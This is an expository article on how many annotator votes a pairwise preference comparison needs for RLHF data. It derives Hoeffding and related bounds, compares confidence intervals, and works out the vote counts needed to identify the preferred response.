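# How many votes a preference comparison needs: estimating a preference probability to a target precision

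## What a vote measures and what the votes are for

A preference comparison shows a person one prompt and two candidate responses and asks which response is better. Developers of large language models collect many of these judgements to train models and to rank finished ones. People often disagree, so a single answer is weak evidence of how a whole population would choose, and whoever pays for the answers has to decide how many to buy. Pollsters and food tasters have long faced the same problem. To solve it, the buyer needs to understand what one answer measures and what they want to find out.

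### Collecting votes

Comparisons are useful where no program can grade a response. A program can check the answer to a sum or run tests on code, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises developers to rely on such checks wherever the task allows. But no program can decide which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, an example Lambert puts to the audience in *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback. People can choose between the poems, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook the course is based on, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves.

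A pair is one prompt with two responses to compare. A vote is one annotator's choice between the two responses, coded 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Real forms often offer more than two options. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, lets them declare a tie. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to lean one way or the other, but the researchers reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training on them. The statistics here concern that binary signal.

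*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA collected judgements on more than 40,000 pairs of responses from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair, choosing among six grades from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or marking neither response as valid. The team then kept the three judgements that agreed most with one another and dropped any pair on which even those three differed widely. This is a reasonable way to remove careless work from training data, but the remaining judgements overstate agreement, so anyone who wants to know what share of people prefer a response needs the votes from before the filter.

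Developers use most such votes to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. They train it to give higher rewards to the responses that annotators preferred, then use reinforcement learning to push a chat model towards responses that score well. The reward model stands in for annotators, who could not read everything a chat model writes during training. The method remains in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, includes a stage of reinforcement learning against an existing open reward model. Its developers collected no new votes.

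### A vote is a draw from a population

Suppose that 75% of the intended population would pick the first of two goldfish poems. If we ask one person at random and record 1 for the first poem and 0 for the second, we get 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli draw, like the flip of a biased coin. Its mean is the preference probability p, the chance that a new vote from the intended population favours the first response. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way, with an annotator drawn at random from a target population. Because p depends on the population, nurses and teenagers may have different values of p for the same two poems.

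Estimating p does not require either answer to be correct. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference data typically have no "true label", because annotators may legitimately want different things. The quarter of people who prefer the second poem are not mistaken, and p = 0.75 describes how preferences are split in the population.

The usual formulas for the number of votes assume that the votes are independent and identically distributed. They are identically distributed if every vote has the same p. They are independent if, for someone who already knew p, the votes in hand would be no help in predicting the next one. In practice this comes down to three conditions:

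- Every annotator judges the same pair, with the same prompt and the same two responses.
- Every vote comes from a fresh annotator, drawn at random from the same population.
- No annotator sees how earlier annotators voted.

The first condition also covers layout. If people slightly favour whatever is on the left, and the first response is always on the left, the votes measure that bias along with the preference. Showing the responses in random order for each vote averages the bias out. Votes that break these conditions may give less information than their number suggests, or may converge on the wrong p.

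The list does not require annotators to share a view, because the probability of a vote depends only on the population average. Three different populations could lie behind the example pair. In a torn population, everyone would pick the first poem with probability 0.75. In a split population, three quarters of the people always pick the first poem and one quarter always pick the second. In a mixed population, half the people pick the first poem with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.6. If q is one annotator's chance of picking the first poem, then the chance that a randomly drawn annotator votes 1 is the average of q over the population, which is 0.75 in all three cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the same averaging to describe votes that depend on "hidden context", such as the annotator's identity.

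Because a vote is either 0 or 1, its mean p fixes its variance at p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 in all three populations. The probability that two fresh annotators both vote 1 is also the same in all three, 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Disagreement between people therefore adds no noise beyond what p already implies. It also cannot be detected from the votes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, cites a result that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of annotator types, and that finding it out requires rankings of three or more responses.

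Asking the same person twice does make a difference. In the split population, an annotator's second vote repeats the first and so adds no information. Both votes are 1 with probability 0.75, instead of 0.5625 for two independent votes.

A pooled vote share may not describe any of the judges who voted. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) repeats an example that Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge tasted each pair of diets five times, so each diet came up in ten comparisons per judge. One judge chose the pork from the first diet once in ten comparisons, and the other chose it seven times. The pooled result is 8 out of 20, which suggests mild dislike but describes neither judge. It is also very weak evidence about what the general public prefers, because the twenty votes came from two people rather than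 from twenty people drawn from that population.

### From votes to rewards

A reward model deals in rewards, and votes come as ones and zeros, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry proposed in that 1952 paper and which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out for chess players in the 1920s. It assumes that p depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, r₁ and r₂, through the logistic function σ:

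p = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Solving for the rewards turns this around:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of p. For the example pair, the odds are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1, so the reward difference is ln 3, about 1.10. Equal rewards give p = 0.5. Votes can't determine the separate rewards, since rewards of 1.10 and 0 predict the same votes as rewards of 6.10 and 5. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) stresses that pairwise data can identify only differences.

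For a single pair, the model assumes almost nothing, because every p strictly between 0 and 1 has exactly one log-odds, which we can call a reward difference. The model constrains the probabilities when several pairs share responses. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the model amounts to a rule that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model requires that they prefer A to C by 9 to 1, so p = 0.9.

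People can break that rule. They may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce. Bradley reported that the model usually fitted well in his long experience with food and consumer tests, and that when it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Responses from language models differ in many ways at once (tone, length, accuracy, willingness to help at all), so good results with food are only weak evidence that the model will fit here. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems about right.

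Training a reward model means choosing parameters that make the observed votes as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. For one vote, let d be the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the other. The model gives that vote probability σ(d), and the training loss is −ln σ(d), which is small when the chosen response has a much higher reward than the other and large when it has a much lower one. Each training step adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

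Suppose the reward model scores the first poem in the example pair 1.10 higher than the second. The loss is then −ln 0.75, about 0.29, for a vote for the first poem and −ln 0.25, about 1.39, for a vote for the second. If three votes in four go to the first poem, the average loss is 0.56. It would be 0.69 if the model scored the poems equally, and 0.63 if it put the first poem ahead by 2. In general, the slope of the average loss at a reward difference of x is σ(x) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(x) = p. Conflicting votes on one pair therefore do no harm to the training, and in this example they keep the reward difference from growing past 1.10.

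### Three questions about one pair

The number of votes we need on a single pair depends heavily on what we want to learn from them. Votes are random, so we also have to accept a small chance δ that the answer is wrong.

Some teams need to estimate p itself, for example to report what share of users prefer a new style of answer. Their estimate must be within some half-width ε of the truth. With ε = 0.05, an estimate for the example pair, whose p is 0.75, must be between 0.70 and 0.80. This takes the most votes when p is near one half, where votes vary most, but even there the number needed stays within a fixed limit for a given ε.

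A team that has to ship one of the two responses only needs to know which one most people prefer. For the example pair, an estimate of 0.60 would serve as well as 0.75, since both favor the first poem. The number of votes needed grows without limit as p approaches one half, and at exactly one half neither response is preferred.

The third quantity a buyer may want is the reward difference, to within a reward error η. This is useful for checking a reward model's scores or replacing them with votes. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) analyses an algorithm that replaces scores with votes. It collects repeated votes on a pair, averages them, and uses the logistic curve to convert the average into a reward difference. The number of votes needed grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, because the curve flattens there and a large change in reward barely changes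 p.

These requests can require very different precision in p. With η = 0.2, any estimate of p between about 0.71 and 0.79 gives a reward difference within 0.2 of the truth for the example pair. For a pair with p = 0.99, the estimate must fall between about 0.988 and 0.992. Yet a team choosing which response to ship would find that second pair very easy, because hardly anybody disagrees about it. Estimates of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by only 0.08 in reward but point to opposite winners. A plan for the number of votes is of little use unless it states which question it answers.

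### When no single pair matters

Many people who collect votes don't need to know p for any particular pair. Wang and colleagues, for example, built their NVIDIA collection to train a reward model that would score new responses well. Such a model pools what it learns from thousands of similar pairs, so it can learn even when each pair has too few votes to estimate its p precisely.

Testing uses votes in much the same way. Visitors to Arena vote on pairs of responses to their own prompts, and the site combines the votes into a ranking of models. According to Lambert, Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparisons to companies.

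In both cases the quantity of interest is a property of a model, averaged over many prompts, and the prompts are themselves a sample. The money for a second vote on an old pair could therefore buy a first vote on a new one. Some teams do buy several votes per pair and keep only the majority choice as the label. Halpern and colleagues observe that this is common in prominent systems and that it discards the degree of agreement as noise. With enough votes behind each majority, the example pair gets the same label as a pair on which everyone agrees. A reward model trained on those labels gets no information about the 0.75, so the labels no longer limit the reward difference to 1.10.

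## Estimating the preference probability to a chosen half-width

The obvious estimate of p is p̂, the share of votes that go to the first response. If 75 of 100 annotators prefer the first goldfish poem, p̂ is 0.75. A different hundred people might have split 71 to 29 or 80 to 20, so the buyer needs enough votes that the chance of p̂ differing from p by more than the half-width ε is at most δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the usual methods require between about 97 and 185 votes when p could be anything. The higher figure is larger mostly because it comes from a simple formula that always holds.

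### From the variance to an exponential bound

One vote has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent votes divides that variance by n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most the variance of the average divided by ε². A single vote's variance is at most 1/4, which it reaches at p = 0.5, so 1/(4δε²) votes are always enough to keep that chance at or below δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 500 votes.

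Chebyshev's inequality requires many more votes than necessary when we want high confidence. Cutting δ to 0.001 raises the required number of votes to 25,000, because the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. The true chance of a large error shrinks exponentially in n, and so does the bound Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. With Hoeffding's bound, 185 votes are enough for δ = 0.05 and 381 for δ = 0.001. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995, when Michel Talagrand added factors missing from two of the theorems.

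### Deriving Hoeffding's bound for votes

Seldin (2025, *Machine Learning*) and Abhishek, Maheshwari and Gujar (2019, *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities*) prove the inequality for any bounded quantities. The proof is a little simpler for votes, which are always 0 or 1.

Call the votes X₁ to Xₙ and start with errors on the high side, where p̂ exceeds p by at least ε. This happens exactly when the deviations X₁ − p, X₂ − p and so on add up to at least nε. Pick any positive number λ, multiply both sides by it and exponentiate. The event is still the same, but we can now apply Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity with mean M reaches a level a with probability at most M/a. Writing E for the mean, we get

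P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) × E[e^(λ(X₁ − p) + … + λ(Xₙ − p))]

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent votes the mean of a product is the product of the means. The last factor is therefore M(λ)ⁿ, where M(λ) = E[e^(λ(X − p))] is the exponential moment of a single vote. Seldin stresses that the proof fails at this step without independence, and that for some dependent quantities the average never converges to the true mean.

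A vote is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so

M(λ) = p e^(λ(1 − p)) + (1 − p) e^(−λp)

Hoeffding's lemma puts a ceiling of e^(λ²/8) on this, whatever p is. To see why, take the logarithm:

φ(λ) = ln M(λ) = −λp + ln(1 − p + p e^λ)

At λ = 0, both φ and its slope are zero. The second derivative of φ is s(1 − s), where s = p e^λ / (1 − p + p e^λ). Since s lies between 0 and 1, s(1 − s) is at most 1/4. Integrating this bound twice from 0 gives φ(λ) ≤ λ²/8.

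Putting the pieces together, the chance of a high error is at most e^(n(λ²/8 − λε)). This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the one that makes the exponent smallest. Setting the derivative λ/4 − ε to zero gives λ = 4ε, and the exponent becomes −2nε²:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

For errors on the low side, swap the labels of the two responses and repeat the argument. The chance of an error in either direction is then at most 2e^(−2nε²). If we require this to be no more than δ and solve for n, we get

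n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The table gives the number of votes for four half-widths, rounded up.

| Half-width ε | Votes at δ = 0.05 | Votes at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Reducing the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes only 44% more votes, while halving the half-width ε takes four times as many. Better methods lower the constant, but for p away from 0 and 1, the number of votes they need still grows as 1/ε².

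Before anyone votes, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing an interval p̂ ± ε that contains p. p is fixed throughout, so once the votes are in, the interval either contains it or doesn't. The bound also holds if the votes come from a finite panel and nobody votes twice, though p is then the share of that panel with the preference. Seldin's informal explanation is that if the people asked so far lean too far one way, those left must lean the other way, which pulls the average back.

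### What a handful of votes can tell us

We can also fix the number of votes and solve for the half-width:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

At δ = 0.05 this gives a half-width of 0.78 for three votes, 0.61 for five and 0.43 for ten. If three annotators split two to one, the interval is 0.67 ± 0.78, which covers every possible value of p. If five annotators all choose the first response, the bound excludes only values below 0.39. Sets as small as NVIDIA's can still be used to train a reward model, but a four-to-one split among five votes is far too little evidence that 80% of annotators would prefer the response.

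This is partly because the bound is loose. If the example pair gets 185 votes, the actual chance of an error above 0.1 is about 0.2% under the binomial distribution, far below the 5% we allowed.

### Taking the variance into account

Hoeffding's bound is the same for every p because the lemma replaces the variance with its largest possible value, 1/4. The variance is much smaller when nearly everyone votes the same way on a pair, for example 0.09 at p = 0.9.

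The normal approximation uses the actual variance. For large n, p̂ follows roughly a bell curve around p with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), and 95% of a bell curve lies within z = 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Setting that distance equal to ε gives

n = z² p(1 − p) / ε²

For ε = 0.1 this is 97 votes at p = 0.5, 73 for the example pair and 35 at p = 0.9.

In the same form, Hoeffding's formula is 2 ln(2/δ) × (1/4) / ε². At δ = 0.05, 2 ln(2/δ) is 7.38, while z² is 3.84. Even at p = 0.5, where 1/4 is the correct variance, Hoeffding's formula therefore requires 1.92 times as many votes. The excess comes from Markov's inequality, which bounds the tail of a bell curve only loosely. For the example pair, 1/4 also overstates the variance, which raises the ratio to about 2.6.

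Chernoff's bound keeps the Markov step and corrects the variance. The derivation is the same as Hoeffding's up to the lemma. Then, instead of replacing φ(λ) with λ²/8, we minimise the exact exponent, which gives

P(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ e^(−n kl(p + ε ‖ p))

where kl(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a coin of bias b explains flips that come up heads a share a of the time. The low side has a matching bound with p − ε. Pinsker's inequality states that kl(a ‖ b) is at least 2(a − b)², and putting that into Chernoff's bound gives Hoeffding's back. Chernoff's bound is therefore always at least as tight.

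Bernstein's inequality is a simpler way to use the variance. For votes it leads to

n ≥ ln(2/δ) × (2p(1 − p) + 2ε/3) / ε²

We can solve this by hand, but the extra term 2ε/3 means it requires more votes than Hoeffding's bound when p is near one half. The table compares the votes needed for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 if we knew p in advance. For Chernoff's bound, we assign half of δ to each tail.

| Method | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
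|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| Bernstein | 210 | 163 | 91 |
| Chernoff | 184 | 150 | 84 |
| Normal approximation | 97 | 73 | 35 |

When p is near 0 or 1, the number of samples needed depends heavily on which bound is used. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes tests of whether language models understand a subject, includes one for how often a model gives a ridiculous answer. To establish that the rate was below 0.00052, the test based on Chernoff's bound needed fewer than 10,000 samples. Hoeffding's formula, with δ = 0.05 on one side, would require about 5.5 million samples even if none of the answers were ridiculous. Few teams need to estimate a preference that precisely, but the choice of bound also matters for ordinary vote counts. If all 100 annotators choose the same response, Hoeffding's bound puts p above 0.86 and Chernoff's puts it above 0.96.

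### Reporting an interval once the votes are in

After collecting the votes, we know p̂ and want an interval for p. Several of the methods above give one directly. The most familiar is the Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which substitutes p̂ for p in the normal approximation. It is a bad choice, although nearly every introductory textbook includes it.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the 95% Wald interval contains p. With 100 votes, it does so 95.2% of the time if p is 0.106, but only 91.1% if p is 0.107. Adding votes can also lower the rate, which at p = 0.5 is 95.1% with 17 votes and 91.9% with 40. These jumps happen because a vote count must be a whole number, so a small change in n or p can push one more possible count outside the range for which the interval contains p. Textbooks usually say to check a condition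 first, such as np(1 − p) being at least 5 or 10, but the case with 40 votes passes that check.

The Wald interval also fails when all the annotators agree. If ten out of ten choose the first response, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point p = 1, even though ten votes don't establish that the whole population agrees.

The Wilson interval avoids this by using the variance at each candidate value of p instead of at p̂. It contains every p for which p̂ lies within z√(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving that condition gives an interval centred on

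(n p̂ + z²/2) / (n + z²)

with half-width

(z√n / (n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

At 95% confidence, the centre of the interval is almost exactly the vote share after adding two imaginary votes for each response. This pulls the estimate towards one half, which matters a lot with ten votes but hardly at all with a thousand.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated from the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of the vote count, rather than from a bell-curve approximation. Suppose 75 of 100 votes go to the first response. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which a count of 75 or more would have probability δ/2. The upper end is the value at which a count of 75 or fewer would also have probability δ/2. Standard statistical software computes both. Statisticians often call the interval "exact", although for most values of p it contains p with probability greater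 than the required 1 − δ.

Chernoff's bound also gives an interval, containing every q for which kl(p̂ ‖ q) is at most ln(2/δ)/n. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine learning research, describes this as a relaxation of the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its appendix also shows that the interval is roughly √(4p̂(1 − p̂)) times as wide as Hoeffding's, which is 0.87 times as wide for a vote share of 0.75 and 0.6 times for a share of 0.9.

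Here are the 95% intervals from each method for two sets of votes.

| Method | 75 votes of 100 | 10 votes of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.614 to 0.886 | 0.57 to 1 |
| Chernoff | 0.622 to 0.854 | 0.69 to 1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.653 to 0.831 | 0.69 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.657 to 0.825 | 0.72 to 1 |
| Wald | 0.665 to 0.835 | 1 to 1 |

The Clopper–Pearson interval lies inside Hoeffding's in both columns, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that it always does. So there is no statistical reason to report a Hoeffding interval for votes coded 0 and 1. At 75 votes out of 100, the Clopper–Pearson interval is also 23% narrower than the interval from Chernoff's bound, which would need around 70% more votes to be as narrow. Seldin calls the gain from using the binomial distribution instead of Chernoff's bound minor, which is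 fair for a textbook about learning theory, where constants rarely matter, but not for deciding how many votes to collect.

Experts disagree about whether to use Wilson or Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". For 40 votes or fewer, they recommend Wilson or the Jeffreys interval, which has a very similar width. For larger samples, they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which at 95% confidence amounts to adding two votes for each response and then using the Wald formula. They want a 95% interval to contain p about 95% of the time, and they accept slightly lower coverage for some values of p.

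In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) study software that estimates a system's unknown probabilities to verify its behaviour. They apply a stricter standard, requiring the interval to contain p at least 95% of the time for every value of p. The plain Wilson interval does not meet this standard, so they use Clopper–Pearson or Wilson with a continuity correction, which widens the interval slightly to allow for vote counts being whole numbers. Wilson's coverage is lowest when p is close to 0 or 1. Brown and colleagues found that for large n, the 95% Wilson interval contains p only about 84% of the time when p is about 0.18/n.

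The Wilson interval seems the better choice for a report on how people feel about one pair, because it is short, easy to compute and has about the right coverage on average. Clopper–Pearson is safer when somebody will rely on the stated δ, or when nearly all the votes agree.

A very small sample gives an imprecise estimate whichever type of interval is used. With Clopper–Pearson, two votes out of three give an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, and four out of five give 0.28 to 0.99. Even five out of five give 0.48 to 1.

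### Planning before anyone votes

Before voting starts we don't know p̂, so we can't tell how wide the interval will be. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that Hoeffding's interval, Clopper–Pearson and the corrected Wilson interval are all widest when the votes split evenly. For Wilson the proof needs a few votes, and three are enough at ordinary values of δ. A number of votes that reaches the chosen half-width for an even split therefore reaches it for any other split. They measure precision by the full width of the interval, so a precision of 0.2 in their work is a half-width of 0.1 here.

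For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, an even split requires 104 votes with Clopper–Pearson and 102 with the corrected Wilson interval. The normal approximation gives 97, which is close to both. For a single pair, we would plan with the normal formula at p = 0.5 and add a few votes if the guarantee must be strict. The same formula gives 25 votes for ε = 0.2, 385 for ε = 0.05 and 9,604 for ε = 0.01.

Bernstein's inequality is little help at this stage, because it needs the variance, which we don't know. We can safely use 1/4 instead, but then even Bennett's inequality, a tighter relative of Bernstein's, is always worse than Hoeffding's, as Meggendorfer and colleagues show. Versions that estimate the variance from the votes help only when p is away from one half and there are many votes.

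A buyer who has good reason to expect a lopsided result can plan for fewer votes. If earlier votes on similar pairs suggest that p is at least 0.9, the normal formula gives 35. But if the annotators turn out to be evenly split, 35 votes give a half-width of about 0.17 instead of 0.1. The buyer will at least be able to see this from the reported interval, which will be too wide. Intervals built for a fixed n lose their coverage guarantee if the buyer checks the interval after every vote and stops as soon as it is narrow enough.

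Hoeffding's formula is still useful because it is easy to compute on a calculator and holds for every n and every p. It also applies when annotators can declare a tie and we code a tie as one half, because its proof requires only independent values between 0 and 1. The Clopper–Pearson calculation does not apply in that case, because the votes no longer follow a binomial distribution. With ties coded this way, the average vote estimates the probability of choosing the first response plus half the probability of a tie, which may not be what the buyer wants.

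### Holding many pairs to the same half-width

So far δ has been the chance of a bad estimate for one pair. Suppose we have 10,000 pairs and want every estimate to be within 0.1 of the truth. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being off by more than that, some almost certainly will be.

This becomes a problem when someone looks for extreme results. Seldin compares it to choosing an archer for a competition on the strength of one trial shot. If enough poor archers take part, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Similarly, among 10,000 pairs, many of those with the highest vote shares will be there by luck.

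The simplest remedy is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If we allow each of N pairs a failure probability of δ/N, the chance of any failure is at most δ. Putting δ/N in place of δ in Hoeffding's formula gives

n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

for each pair. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Pairs N | Votes per pair | Votes in total |
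|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 |
| 100 | 415 | 41,500 |
| 10,000 | 645 | 6,450,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 876 | 876,000,000 |

The number of votes per pair grows only with the logarithm of N. At a half-width of ±0.1, each tenfold increase in the number of pairs adds about 115 votes per pair, so 10,000 pairs need about three and a half times as many votes per pair as a single pair does. Halving the half-width to ±0.05 adds far more, raising the requirement for 10,000 pairs from 645 to 2,580 votes each.

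The union bound does not require the results for different pairs to be independent, so the same annotators can vote on many pairs, as they do in practice, provided that the votes within each pair are independent. If the pairs are independent too, we can multiply their chances of success and give each pair a failure probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), which is slightly more than δ/N. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend this but note that the benefit shrinks as N grows. For 10,000 pairs, it lowers the number of votes needed per pair from 645 to 644.

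Hoeffding's bound also exceeds the normal formula by a smaller percentage here than for a single pair, because the excess shrinks as δ gets smaller and the union bound makes each pair's share of δ very small, 0.000005 in this case. The normal formula at p = 0.5 gives about 520 votes, so the excess is 24%, down from 92% for a single pair. Planning with 520 would be unwise, because the normal approximation is least reliable far out in the tails. When reporting the results, Clopper–Pearson intervals with the same δ/N are a sound choice and somewhat narrower than Hoeffding's.

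Many buyers don't need all 10,000 estimates to be within 0.1 at the same time. With 185 votes per pair, the average number of estimates that miss by more than 0.1 is at most 500 by Hoeffding's bound. The true average, calculated from the binomial distribution, is below 100 even if annotators are evenly split on every pair. This plan takes 1.85 million votes instead of 6.45 million. It is good enough for describing how preferences vary across the whole collection, but poorly suited to picking out the most lopsided pairs and quoting their vote shares.

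## Finding which response is preferred

The number of votes needed to find the preferred response depends on the gap Δ, the distance of p from one half. The example pair has p = 0.75, so its gap is 0.25. Nine votes are enough to find its preferred response with 95% reliability, while estimating its p to within 0.1 takes about 73 votes even by the normal approximation. But for a pair with p = 0.51, finding the preferred response with the same reliability takes nearly 7,000 votes.

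### How often the majority is wrong

The natural rule is to pick whichever response gets more votes. Suppose p is above one half, so that most people prefer the first response. The majority can only be wrong if the vote share p̂ comes out at one half or less, which means that it falls short of p by at least Δ. Hoeffding's bound for errors on one side, with Δ in place of ε, limits the chance of that:

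P(majority wrong) ≤ e^(−2nΔ²)

If we require this to be no more than δ and solve for n, we get

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²)

This formula has ln(1/δ) where the formula for estimating p had ln(2/δ), because an estimate that is too high still identifies the preferred response.

The table compares this formula's results with the smallest odd number of votes that keeps the error at most 5% under the binomial distribution. The last entry comes from the normal approximation, which is very accurate for that many votes.

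| p | Gap Δ | Votes by the formula | Votes actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 150 | 67 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 600 | 269 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 14,979 | about 6,760 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many votes. For small gaps, the formula gives a little over twice the number needed. The excess is larger for pairs where one response is strongly preferred, because the formula ignores the lower variance of those votes. The binomial calculation is better when planning for a specific gap, and it takes one line in any statistics package.

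Many collections have only three or five votes per pair. This is how often the majority of so few votes picks the preferred response:

| p | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 59% |

Going from one vote to five barely helps on a close pair. Three votes reach 95% reliability only if p is at least 0.865, and five only if p is at least 0.811.

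If ties are settled by a coin flip, an even number of votes is no more accurate than one vote fewer. Four votes, for example, are right exactly as often as three. The fourth vote matters only when the first three split two to one and it joins the losing side, which replaces the majority's decision with a coin flip. It is as likely to do this to a correct decision as to a wrong one, so overall accuracy stays the same.

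### Why no rule avoids the cost of a small gap

No rule that uses a fixed number of votes beats taking the majority. Rules that stop early when the votes are lopsided can do better on average, but only up to a limit, which we can find by working out how well votes can distinguish two coins with different biases.

Suppose we already know that p is either 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ. Any rule that reliably finds the preferred response must be able to tell which of the two it is. Write w for the log-odds ln((1/2 + Δ)/(1/2 − Δ)). Each vote for the first response adds w to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two coins, and each vote for the second subtracts w. If p is really 1/2 + Δ, the average change per vote is

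(1/2 + Δ)w − (1/2 − Δ)w = 2Δw

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coins. For small gaps w is about 4Δ, so the divergence is about 8Δ².

If a rule collects T votes on average, the log-likelihood ratio grows on average to T × 2Δw. This also holds for rules that decide when to stop by looking at the votes, as long as they use only the votes already in hand (a result known as Wald's identity). Now consider the rule's final answer. It must be "first" with probability at least 1 − δ for one coin and at most δ for the other. An answer worked out from the votes cannot separate the coins better than the votes themselves do, so the total divergence must be at least the divergence between those two probabilities, (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ). This gives

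T ≥ (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / (2Δw)

At δ = 0.05 the numerator is 2.65. For p = 0.6 the denominator is 0.081, so every rule needs at least 33 votes on average. The limit is about 5 votes for the example pair and 132 at p = 0.55. These limits are roughly half the fixed vote counts in the first table, so stopping early could save about half the votes at this reliability. But the limit grows as 1/Δ² for any method of collecting or counting independent votes on the pair.

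This argument is generous to the rule, because it assumes that the buyer knows the size of the gap and lacks only its direction. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, drop that assumption. They study how many noisy comparisons it takes to put items in order when nothing is known about the gaps, and the first step of their proof deals with just two items. They show that a rule which is right with probability 1 − δ for every possible gap needs an average number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as

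(1/Δ²) × (ln ln(1/Δ) + ln(1/δ))

The first term in the brackets accounts for not knowing the gap. A buyer who doesn't know the gap has to keep checking the votes as they come in, and each check is another chance to mistake luck for a preference. On an evenly split pair, the lead of one response over the other reaches about √(2n ln ln n) again and again as the number of votes n grows. A stopping rule must therefore require a larger lead than that, or it will eventually pick a response by chance.

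The extra term is small in practice. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.0, while ln ln(1/Δ) is 0.8 for a gap of 0.1 and 1.5 for a gap of 0.01. Ren and colleagues don't specify the constant in front, so their result shows how the number of votes grows but not how many are needed. They also had to correct an earlier version of the result. A rule can be tuned to be quick at certain gaps, so the iterated-logarithm term applies to nearly all gaps, but not every one. They also give an algorithm that achieves the same growth, so the extra term is not just a weakness of the proof.

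### Choosing the smallest gap that matters

The number of votes needed grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so a plan with a fixed number of votes needs a minimum gap. The buyer can assume one from earlier votes on similar pairs, or decide which splits are too close to matter. If a split closer than 55 to 45 makes no difference to the team, 269 votes are enough. Larger gaps make the majority more reliable, so the 5% limit holds for every pair with a gap of at least 0.05.

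On pairs below the minimum, the majority is still right more often than not, but with no useful guarantee. Mistakes on these pairs also do little harm. If p is 0.52 and the team ships the second response, it satisfies 48% of people instead of 52%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss regret, and it equals 2Δ whenever the team picks the wrong response.

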